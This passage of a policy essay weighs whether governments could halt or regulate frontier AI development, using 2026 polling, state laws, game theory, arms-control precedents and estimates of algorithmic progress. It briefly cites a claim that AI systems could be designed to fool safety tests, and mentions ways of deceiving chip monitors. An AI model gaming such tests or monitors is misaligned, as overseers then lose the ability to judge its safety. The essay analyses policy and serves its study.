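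NVIDIA's experience with Megaspeed is a warning about relying on companies to police a trade they profit from. A certifier would be more independent than a chip seller, but it would still compete with other certifiers for developers' business. Voluntary certification is also least effective for the developers who cause the most concern, because a company could stay out if it expected to fail or valued a lead over its competitors more than legal protection.

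Ball notes that only a few firms build frontier systems, so the law can deal with them "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity". This supports his case for starting with the frontier, but it also supports direct regulation. He thinks nobody is likely to achieve absolute control over AI development and that governance should aim for "a modicum of order", so his framework is not designed to enforce a halt. A private certifier could examine a willing company's safety work, but it could not search a military base or seize smuggled chips.

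### Would a ban need fewer officials?

David Krueger, an AI researcher, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the shortage of expertise. His essay *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* describes several judgments that inspectors wouldn't have to make under a stop. If governments permit some uses of AI chips, they must agree on which ones. A user might split a forbidden task into many permitted ones, which could be easier to hide than to detect. If governments permit new models that pass safety tests, they need tests that work. Krueger says that no existing set of tests can show that an AI system won't "go rogue", and that developers could design systems to fool any particular test. The United States and China might also disagree about what counts as safe.

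He also considers how long governments would have to respond to a violation. Where chips and AI systems are in everyday use, a state could leave the treaty and adapt an existing model within days. If governments had dismantled the chip supply chain, a violator would need years to rebuild it, leaving time for negotiation.

This argument is about a much more drastic policy than a cap on training. Krueger has in mind a treaty that removes the means of making AI chips, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would let existing models keep running. The work left for officials depends on which policy governments choose:

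| Policy | What officials would have to judge |
|---|---|
| Dismantling the AI chip supply chain | Whether any factories or stocks of chips remain |
| Halting training but running existing models | Whether any permitted chips are secretly training a model or doing AI research |
| Supervised development | Whether each new model is safe enough to build |

People who want to slow AI down often compare a global shutdown with a "controlled takeoff", in which frontier development would continue slowly under supervision and researchers would use AI systems they could still control to help make later ones safe. Both plans begin by gathering AI chips at sites that governments can inspect. This is a huge undertaking, and any government that had managed it would already have inspectors, records and legal powers. At least at the start, the two plans therefore differ less in the government capacity they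 need than one might expect from their names.

A controlled takeoff needs more skilled officials than a halt does. They would have to tell safer training runs from more dangerous ones, often using evidence from the companies seeking permission. Those companies would have strong reasons to lobby them, and officials who didn't understand the technology might hand out approvals as favors. A rule that everyone stops is simpler for rival governments to agree on and for outsiders to check.

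The risk of cheating weakens the case for a simple ban. If everyone else has stopped, even a small secret project could take the lead, whereas if development continues in the open, a cheat with a few thousand hidden chips has to catch up with legal projects that have many more. A reader who replied to Krueger argued that safety testing keeps development in the hands of visible companies, while under a pause development would happen "by rogue actors or in secret". A ban could therefore need fewer safety experts but more investigators. Krueger would presumably answer that a secret project can't get far without chips, but this is persuasive only if governments have found and removed nearly all of them.

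His argument also sets politics aside in an unusual way. In a discussion below the essay, a reader asked why he treats a government's decision to sign a treaty as political but its decision to break one as a practical difficulty. Krueger replied that he imagines a magic wand that gets a policy adopted but doesn't control how anyone behaves afterward. This is a stricter test than governmental feasibility, which assumes that governments keep trying. The stricter test makes detailed regulation look worse, because regulation gives a half-hearted government more ways to cheat. If two governments both sincerely wanted to comply, a ban would have much less of an advantage over regulation, although they would still lack reliable safety tests.

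In *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, Manheim largely agrees with Krueger but objects to making people choose between treaties and domestic regulation. He argues that the two rely on overlapping capacities. National rules can establish audits, set clear definitions and fund enforcement, which a treaty could then use. On this view, hiring staff to check safety reports today also helps a government prepare for a stricter limit later. This seems right for staff who understand AI systems and data centers, but less so for the officers who would hunt for smuggled chips.

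A lasting ban would have to cover research, and it would then lose most of its simplicity. In a comment on Manheim's essay, a reader asks where officials would draw the line between forbidden work and ordinary progress in chip design, algorithms or computational neuroscience. Officials would have to judge individual projects, much as a safety regulator judges individual models. The researchers they would have to watch would also far outnumber the staff BIS has to enforce all its export controls.

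## Can governments be persuaded to restrict AI development?

Several governments have required AI developers to disclose more about their work, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit the training of frontier models. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, though other issues matter more to them when they vote. People who want a halt therefore often hope that attitudes will change suddenly, perhaps after an accident.

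### What Americans say they want

In late September 2026, the polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought it was too fast, a quarter thought it was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

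Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a ban. A survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette came closer to asking about a ban. It found that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). But this result doesn't show what voters think the government should do about it, or what they would give up to stop it.

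The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more informative because the 1,007 likely voters it surveyed had to choose between policies. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is close to the halts that treaty advocates propose.

| Choice offered in June 2026 | Chose the stricter policy | Chose the looser policy | Not sure |
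|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the same ban falls from 63 to 21 percent when voters can choose safety standards instead. The institute recruited its sample from volunteers on online panels, so small differences in its results mean little, but a 42-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The institute interprets the 63 percent more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition.

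Another question in the survey seems to point the other way. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Taken literally, this is also a conditional halt, though a looser one, since it would allow models more powerful than today's. Much of the difference probably comes from the question format, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody offers an alternative. Campaigners could truthfully cite the 82 percent and opponents the 21 percent, even though the same people gave both answers over the same two days.

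Other polls fit the view that Americans want restraint but not prohibition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to managing the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Fox result suggests that the argument about competition with China persuades fewer voters than its prominence in Washington might imply. However, "careful" is an attractive word, and the question did not say how much of a lead the country might lose.

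The AI Policy Institute also found 55 percent support for international coordination, with 26 percent opposed. That question was about setting standards with allies, so the result is poor evidence of how voters would react to a treaty with China that let Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

### How much voters care

Politicians also have to know whether the issue will affect how people vote, which pollsters call its salience. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, who could name several issues as among the most important to their vote. Eighty-five percent named the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI.

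Those figures overstate AI's priority because respondents could choose as many issues as they liked. In the election-day *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the single most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly 3 in 10 for every other issue combined. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, likewise puts the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of voters' priorities.

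AI can seem much more pressing when pollsters ask a different question. A Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters found that they saw AI regulation as urgent and ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. But respondents can call an issue urgent without giving up anything else, whereas voting on the basis of AI means not voting on the basis of grocery prices.

AI matters most to voters when it affects the place where they live. EconoTimes reports that 72 percent of adults in a Quinnipiac University poll opposed an AI data center in their own community. In a Gallup poll, 30 percent of registered voters called data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. A candidate can win support by opposing a local data center without having a view on superintelligence.

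Neither party has much of a reputation to defend on AI. According to Labow, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. Either party could therefore take up the issue, but so far neither has needed to do so to win.

### Is opposition "a mile wide and an inch deep"?

Two readers argued over this evidence in 2026 in the comments on an essay by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. One doubted that an international treaty to stop advanced AI was achievable, writing that hostility to AI was everywhere but "a mile wide and an inch deep", and that AI did not appear among the issues Gallup's respondents called most important. On this view, voters would punish any politician who seriously damaged the economy to pause AI, and only superficial laws would win votes, such as rules on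 how much water data centers use. It might take mass unemployment or a frightening accident to change this.

The more hopeful reader largely accepted this description of the public but thought the trend mattered more than the current state of opinion. A growing number of senior people in government and AI companies seemed to take the risk of extinction seriously, and some were drafting bills. This reader also questioned the economic argument, asking whether voters would notice enough damage to change their votes if a treaty banned new and more powerful systems but let people keep using existing ones.

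Repeated polls can test part of the claim about direction. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in summer 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. It was 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. General concern has therefore hardly changed for three years, even though AI has become far more capable.

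Opinions on more specific questions have changed. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, according to the same Pew survey. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent in about a year. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell slightly, from 31 to 27 percent, but was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

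The skeptic's argument about ordinary voters is therefore stronger, although voters do now notice the issue, which 35 percent of adults count among the most important to their vote. The hopeful reader's evidence about officials and executives is harder to check because no poll tracks them in the same way, but it may matter more. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

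Some campaigners who lobby Congress think public opinion matters mainly because it can make legislators feel safe speaking out. They expect many legislators to fear superintelligence once they understand it, but to keep quiet until they know voters will support them. If they are right, broad but shallow public agreement could be enough. It would not be enough for a policy that hurt a powerful industry, because the industry and its allies would care a great deal about stopping it.

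### What governments have adopted and what they have blocked

The laws passed so far mostly require disclosure. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.

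New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

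None of the three laws limits how large a model a company may train. They are much closer to the reporting duties that governments can both adopt and carry out than to a compute limit. Still, legislators moved from disclosure to audits in less than a year, which shows that they can tighten rules once a weaker version is in place.

The European Union, by contrast, has delayed part of its AI Act. The act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. European governments were able to agree quickly to prohibit a narrow use that almost nobody defends, while giving companies more time to meet broad and expensive requirements.

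In the United States, opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them at the federal level. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Mousicos reports that Congress had passed no AI law by the end of October 2026, so there was no national override or safety rule.

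In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16 percent of voters wanted to take the power to regulate AI away from the states altogether. Half preferred to leave it with the states until there is a federal law, and another 20 percent would leave it with them permanently. The Senate vote fits that opinion, but state officials from both parties had also objected to losing their powers, so the vote doesn't prove that public opinion was decisive. Blocking a proposal is also easier than passing one, and the obstacles in Congress that protect state AI laws would also hinder a federal limit on training.

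Lobbyists have more influence when voters pay little attention to an issue. A legislator who expects to lose few votes over AI may still fear a well-funded opponent. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic responded to such spending in February 2026 by giving $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

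The industry is divided over regulation, and its public statements don't reliably predict how companies would respond to a particular bill. An executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still oppose a law that would slow only their own company. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports the argument companies have used most often against new rules, that such rules could put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

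### What would Washington and Beijing accept?

The skeptical reader of Hubinger's essay used three games from game theory to sort governments and companies by how they rank the possible outcomes. In each game, two players choose whether to pause or race.

| Game | A player's ranking of the outcomes, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both pause; I race alone; both race; I pause alone |
| Prisoner's dilemma | I race alone; both pause; both race; I pause alone |
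| Deadlock | I race alone; both race; both pause; I pause alone |

In a stag hunt, each player will pause if it is confident that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would be better off if both paused, but each is tempted to cheat, so an agreement needs reliable verification. In a deadlock, a player prefers an open race to a joint pause, so inspections would not change its mind and others would have to offer it something else it wanted. The skeptic thought the US government was in a deadlock and did not know where to put China.

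Trump's public statements don't show which game he is playing. Ortutay and Sanders report that he opposes slowing AI because China would gain an advantage, but a player in any of the three games would have that reason not to pause alone. His response to a serious Chinese offer to stop at the same time would be better evidence. If he refused even with good verification, the skeptic would be right.

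The American and Chinese governments have agreed on much less than restricting AI development. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers one use of AI and does not limit what systems either country can train.

According to the commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, such an agreement is easier to reach because some restraints benefit a country whether or not its rival observes them. A military that lets its own machines escalate a conflict without permission endangers itself first, so it has reason to require human approval for lethal force. A direct line for crises caused by automated systems is similar. The commentary argues that keeping such promises could build a "thin track record" for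 deeper cooperation. That is plausible but slow, and a record of answering crisis calls would not give either side much confidence that the other had stopped a secret training run.

### Could opinion change suddenly?

Krueger argues that stopping AI would be easier than regulating it. He also thinks a halt may win support more easily than people expect, because only a small increase in concern separates a society that would do nothing substantial about AI from one so alarmed that getting rid of advanced AI chips looks moderate. If he is right, the Overton window, the range of policies politicians can back without losing much support, could shift quickly from weak rules to a halt.

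He thinks people misjudge this because they imagine the politics of AI as if the danger were not real. Someone who believed there was a 10 percent chance of human extinction within ten years would not consider dismantling chips extreme. He also expects the public to distrust subtler policies. Rules that keep AI under the control of companies or governments do little for people who fear losing their jobs, mass surveillance or a world in which humans no longer matter. Voters would also have to trust experts with the details of a complicated scheme, whereas "stop" is easy to understand.

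A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe as the public sees it and *L* the harm it would do. Regulation removes a share *r* of the risk at a cost *c*, and a halt removes a larger share *R* at a higher cost *C*. Someone who weighs expected harm against cost will then prefer:

regulation to doing nothing if *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*)

a halt to regulation if *p* > (*C* − *c*) / ((*R* − *r*) × *L*)

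Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 1,000, that regulation removes 30 percent of the risk at a cost of 3, and that a halt removes 80 percent at a cost of 10. People will want regulation once they put the risk above 1 percent, and a halt once they put it above 1.4 percent. The range between the two is as narrow as Krueger suggests. But if people think a halt would cost 100, they will not prefer it until they put the risk above 19 percent. The range also widens if they trust regulation to work. His argument therefore holds only if the public is frightened and also thinks that a halt would cost fairly little and that regulation would be fairly useless.

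Current polls don't show such a public. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, two-thirds of voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban. Even support for banning local data centers, which people strongly dislike, fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative was a center whose AI systems had to meet safety rules. Krueger could fairly reply that these voters don't yet take the danger seriously, so we can't infer much from their answers about what they would want if they did. But then current polls can't confirm his prediction either.

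#### COVID-19

The response to COVID-19 is the clearest recent case of drastic policies becoming acceptable within weeks. A few months before the lockdowns, hardly any politician would have campaigned on closing schools and restaurants nationwide. The World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11, 2020. Eight days later, California ordered its residents to stay at home, and by early April at least 42 states had issued similar orders. The Senate approved about $2 trillion in economic relief by 96 votes to 0.

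This supports Krueger on the speed of change, but less so on how narrow the band is. Countries facing the same virus chose quite different policies, so frightened people did not all conclude that only the most drastic measure made sense. Sweden kept many businesses open and relied heavily on advice, and South Korea avoided a national lockdown by testing widely and tracing contacts.

The American restrictions were also short-lived. Protesters were demanding an end to them by April, and most states had begun to reopen by the end of May, while the virus was still spreading. This makes COVID-19 a discouraging precedent for a halt that might last decades. During the pandemic, daily news of deaths reminded voters of the danger. A successful halt would prevent the harm that could serve as a reminder, and voters could come to think that the danger had been exaggerated.

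#### Mythos

A more direct test came in 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. According to the AI Policy Institute, the company acted first, limiting the model in April to a vetted group of partners who would use it for defense.

The government's part is less clear. According to an opinion article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. The article mentions the episode only in passing and doesn't name the models or the legal power the department used, so it is weak evidence of exactly what the government did to Mythos. Anthropic introduced a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, so the suspension did not become a lasting limit.

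If the account is accurate, an administration that opposes slowing AI down ordered a company to withdraw its best products once officials saw a specific danger. That is a large change for a government with no federal AI law. But the order covered only the use of particular models from one company and did not stop anyone from training a more powerful one. Anthropic also pointed out that other companies' systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that caused concern.

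The episode also shows that the response depends on the kind of danger. When people fear that hackers will misuse AI, one natural response is to give defenders better AI as soon as possible. An accident would help the case for a halt mainly if the public blamed the development of more powerful systems, rather than criminals, a careless company or China. Campaigners and companies would each give their own account within hours, and the facts might not be enough to settle the dispute.

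### Technologies that states gave up

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases that suggest states sometimes give up powerful technologies, contrary to a common reason for pessimism about restricting AI. By his count, states considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

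Some of his cases involve computing. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. In the early 1990s, DARPA, the American military research agency, closed a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical uses of computers.

Maas warns that cases in which states chose not to build a weapon are easy to miss. The weapons that states built are well known, while those they rejected get little attention, and some may have left no public record. People also explain away the known cases by saying that the technology could never have worked, or that the state would have raced to build it if it had seen a chance. As a result, restraint looks rarer than it was.

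His warning makes it hard to turn the list into a probability. To use invented numbers again, suppose historians know of 50 promising technologies that states built and 10 that they gave up. Restraint would seem to happen about 17 percent of the time. If another 20 abandoned projects were missing from the record, the true figure would be 30 in 80, or about 38 percent. Nobody knows how many are missing, and the rate also depends on which technologies count as promising.

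Maas finds that many of the programs ended because of cost, doubts about whether the project would work, or quarrels between officials. States apparently held back because of risk, treaty commitments or public pressure in only a few cases. A government that cancels a nuclear-powered aircraft because it is expensive has not shown that it would cancel something it badly wanted. Maas also says that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Earlier projects often had a single institution in control and a long, uncertain path to any payoff, with no profitable uses along the way. AI companies already earn money from their current models while they work on better ones.

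His cases show that restraint is possible, but the fairest comparison for a halt would be with technologies that were already making money, and the historical record for those is less encouraging.

This evidence is better for predicting small steps than large ones. Voters in both parties support safety standards, several states have passed disclosure laws, and further laws on audits and testing would be unsurprising even without a dramatic event. A halt would be a much bigger change, and neither polls nor precedents are a sound basis for estimating its probability. A pollster in January 2020 could have measured American attitudes to public health perfectly and still failed to foresee the stay-at-home orders of March. Many voters naming AI as their most important issue, or an American president offering to stop if China does, would be better signs of a coming halt than another poll majority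 for "slowing down".

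## How does each answer change the other?

An American president who offered to stop training frontier models if China did the same would still have to decide whether to believe China's answer. That decision would depend partly on inspections, so a government's ability to enforce a limit affects its willingness to accept one. Its willingness also affects its ability to enforce the limit. A government that loses interest in a limit may stop inspecting, and a limit may become harder to enforce if a government waits too long to adopt it.

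### Inspections as a reason to agree

Consider a state that would gain *G* from a joint halt, compared with an open race, but would lose *L* if it stopped while its rival secretly continued. Let *c* be the chance that the rival cheats, and *d* the chance of catching it early enough to resume training without lasting harm. On average, signing is better than racing if:

(1 − *c*) × *G* > *c* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

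Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 10, *L* is 40 and the rival has a 50 percent chance of cheating. The state should then sign only if inspectors would catch more than 75 percent of violations in time. It should refuse if they would catch half and accept if they would catch 90 percent, even though its leaders' fear of AI and distrust of the rival are the same in both cases. Better inspections may also deter the rival from cheating, which lowers *c*. But if *G* is negative, the state is in a deadlock that better inspections cannot resolve.

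The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow show that even deep distrust doesn't rule out intrusive inspections, which is why Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent. New START, the last of them, took effect in 2011 and, according to *After New START* (2026), capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, the two governments also exchanged data regularly, showed each other new types of weapon and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring equipment. Before the COVID-19 pandemic they made 18 inspection visits a year. The negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

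It is harder to show that inspections caused these agreements. Both governments already wanted to limit nuclear weapons, and inspections helped them do so. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept similar checks on AI, but thinks they might if they came to see the checks as necessary to avoid a catastrophe. In that case, some of the political will would have to exist before the checks were adopted.

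The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (the JCPOA) shows that excellent inspections may not be enough to win political support. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) quotes the arms control scholar Steven Miller, who says that no state had ever willingly accepted so many constraints or so much transparency. American opponents still objected, according to the paper, because the deal let Iran enrich some uranium and its limits would expire. Inspections can reassure people who fear the other side will cheat, but not people who think the agreement allows too much. Better chip monitoring would likewise do little to persuade a senator who wants the United States to win the AI race.

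A state can also show good faith by acting first. Some people argue that the United States should restrict its own AI companies before asking China for a treaty, because Chinese negotiators have little reason to believe American warnings about AI while American companies continue unchecked. Domestic limits would be convincing because the United States would be giving something up. But China might welcome the limits and keep training, which is the risk that *L* represents in the calculation.

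New START's last years show how a loss of political will can weaken a government's capacity. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Washington tried to restart them in 2022, but Moscow refused, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. This political decision left American officials less able to tell whether Russia was complying, even though nobody had found a way to defeat the inspections. By January 2025, the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports, the State Department could say only that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it.

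### What governments could lose by waiting

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett starts by asking whether major governments would still be able to restrict further frontier development enough if they came to believe it posed unacceptable risks. This is the governmental feasibility question applied to a later date. Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose that ability and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

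| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Methods of defeating chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new training paradigms and gains from running models for longer | Training spread across many small sites; failed research restrictions | |
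| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | | |
| Political feasibility | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The five developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse are all technical, while three of the four he rates reversible are political. If he is right, a government can recover from a period of unwillingness to act more easily than it can reverse some of the technical changes that happen during that period.

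The reason is clearest for dangerous models, where a state could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett's category includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, help build another model that could, or become dangerous after modification. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. If a state can't prove deletion, governments would have to monitor the far more numerous computers that could run the model.

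This creates a timing problem. Many people expect that a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities will create the political will for a halt, but the demonstration might come from a model that nobody could verifiably delete. A demonstration by a weaker system would be more useful, though it would probably frighten people less.

Political expectations can also reduce the capacity to enforce a treaty before one exists. Barnett suggests that states expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips to keep some outside it. If they did, negotiating the ban could make it harder to enforce. Large investments made in expectation of continued progress would make stopping politically harder, as would people's growing reliance on AI at work and at home. Unemployment or misuse of AI could shift public opinion in favor of stopping.

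Technical and political problems can reinforce each other. Barnett also marks which of the 15 developments cause or worsen others. He links nine of them to states' refusal of international inspections, and five of those nine are technical. For instance, if engineers found a way to deceive chip monitors, governments might refuse to rely on them. That refusal would make hidden chips harder to find and could cause research restrictions to fail.

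These ratings are Barnett's own judgments, and he works for an institute that wants a halt, so he has a reason to stress the dangers of delay. Some are hard to dispute; for example, nobody can recall every copy of a published method. Others are less certain, such as his rating of the refusal of inspections as reversible. American and Russian inspectors never returned to each other's bases under New START after the pause in 2020. An irreversible change may also do little harm at first. A slightly more efficient training method can't be unlearned, but a compute limit could still work despite it.

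Barnett acknowledges that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He concludes that governments should act early. On its own, this argument would justify action at any date, so its strength depends on how small a burden early action imposes. Most of his recommendations would impose a fairly small one. Officials would track chips and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and the United States and China would tell each other where their major data centers are. Even these steps need some political will, but much less than a halt does.

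### How quickly does a fixed limit weaken?

Algorithmic progress means improvements in training methods that let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls to between a third and a sixtieth of its previous level each year. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of *F* is:

*t* = log *F* / log *g* years

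| Yearly improvement | Time to need a tenth of the computation | Time to need a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | 6.7 months | 13.5 months |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires no permission below 10²², a hundredth as much. At these rates, it would take between 13.5 months and 4.2 years before developers could train the equivalent of a model at the forbidden threshold without permission. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the treaty leaves unmonitored, could train such a model in about a week. Governments could lower both thresholds, but each reduction would bring more computers under inspection and probably meet more opposition, so a technical change would also make the limit harder to keep politically.

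The calculation is not reliable over long periods. If progress continued at threefold a year for 20 years, a run that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take a single H100 less than a third of a second. Progress would presumably slow long before then. But the calculation supports Barnett's view that only a very short halt could work without research restrictions.

A low limit may weaken more slowly than these estimates imply, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. An improvement that companies measure at the frontier may therefore help less in a secret training run on a few chips.

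Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains at small scale. They combined publicly available training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. At that scale, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year, which is below Barnett's range. Leading companies may have improved faster with methods they keep secret. The result also complicates research restrictions, because officials would have to monitor people who collect and filter data as well as those who design models.

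A limit on chips might slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to:

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, cutting research compute by 90 percent while leaving labor unchanged would slow research to about 35 percent of its previous speed. An improvement that would have taken two years would take nearly six. Some critics of a halt expect an at least partly opposite effect, because more researchers would look for methods that need few chips if governments closed large data centers to them. Both effects could occur, and nobody has tested which would be larger under a real ban.

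#### A faster fall in loss

Recent OpenAI data suggest that governments may have less time than older estimates imply. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published this loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

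This doesn't mean that algorithmic progress became seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more chips or more data. The figures also come from one company's models and a test set drawn from its own code. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast rate may not last. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of AI capability show no matching break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

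Even a one-time jump would matter for a limit, because officials would have to react within months. A limit designed for uneven progress would be safer than one designed for a steady average.

Pachocki has proposed pacing AI development by loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that companies would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because a more efficient pretraining method would bring a developer to the loss limit sooner, but would help it stay below the compute limit. However, inspectors would need access to a model to measure its loss, while they can count chips without access to a company's software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores are hard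 to compare between companies, partly because their models divide text into pieces differently. A limit on loss might therefore stay useful for longer, but rivals might be less willing to accept it because it is harder to check.

Both kinds of limit can also miss what happens after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and developers reward good results. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on this stage. Developers look for ways around a limit once governments adopt it, so a study of enforcement that assumes their behavior won't change will be too optimistic.

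### How long does the will have to last?

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, which is longer than any of three well-known nuclear agreements held.

| Agreement | In force | First withdrawal or suspension by a main party | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | December 1994 to December 2009 | None | It expired on schedule |
| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | Russia, after 12 years | It expired with no replacement |
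| Iran deal | January 2016 to September 2025 | The United States, after a little over 2 years | European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions |

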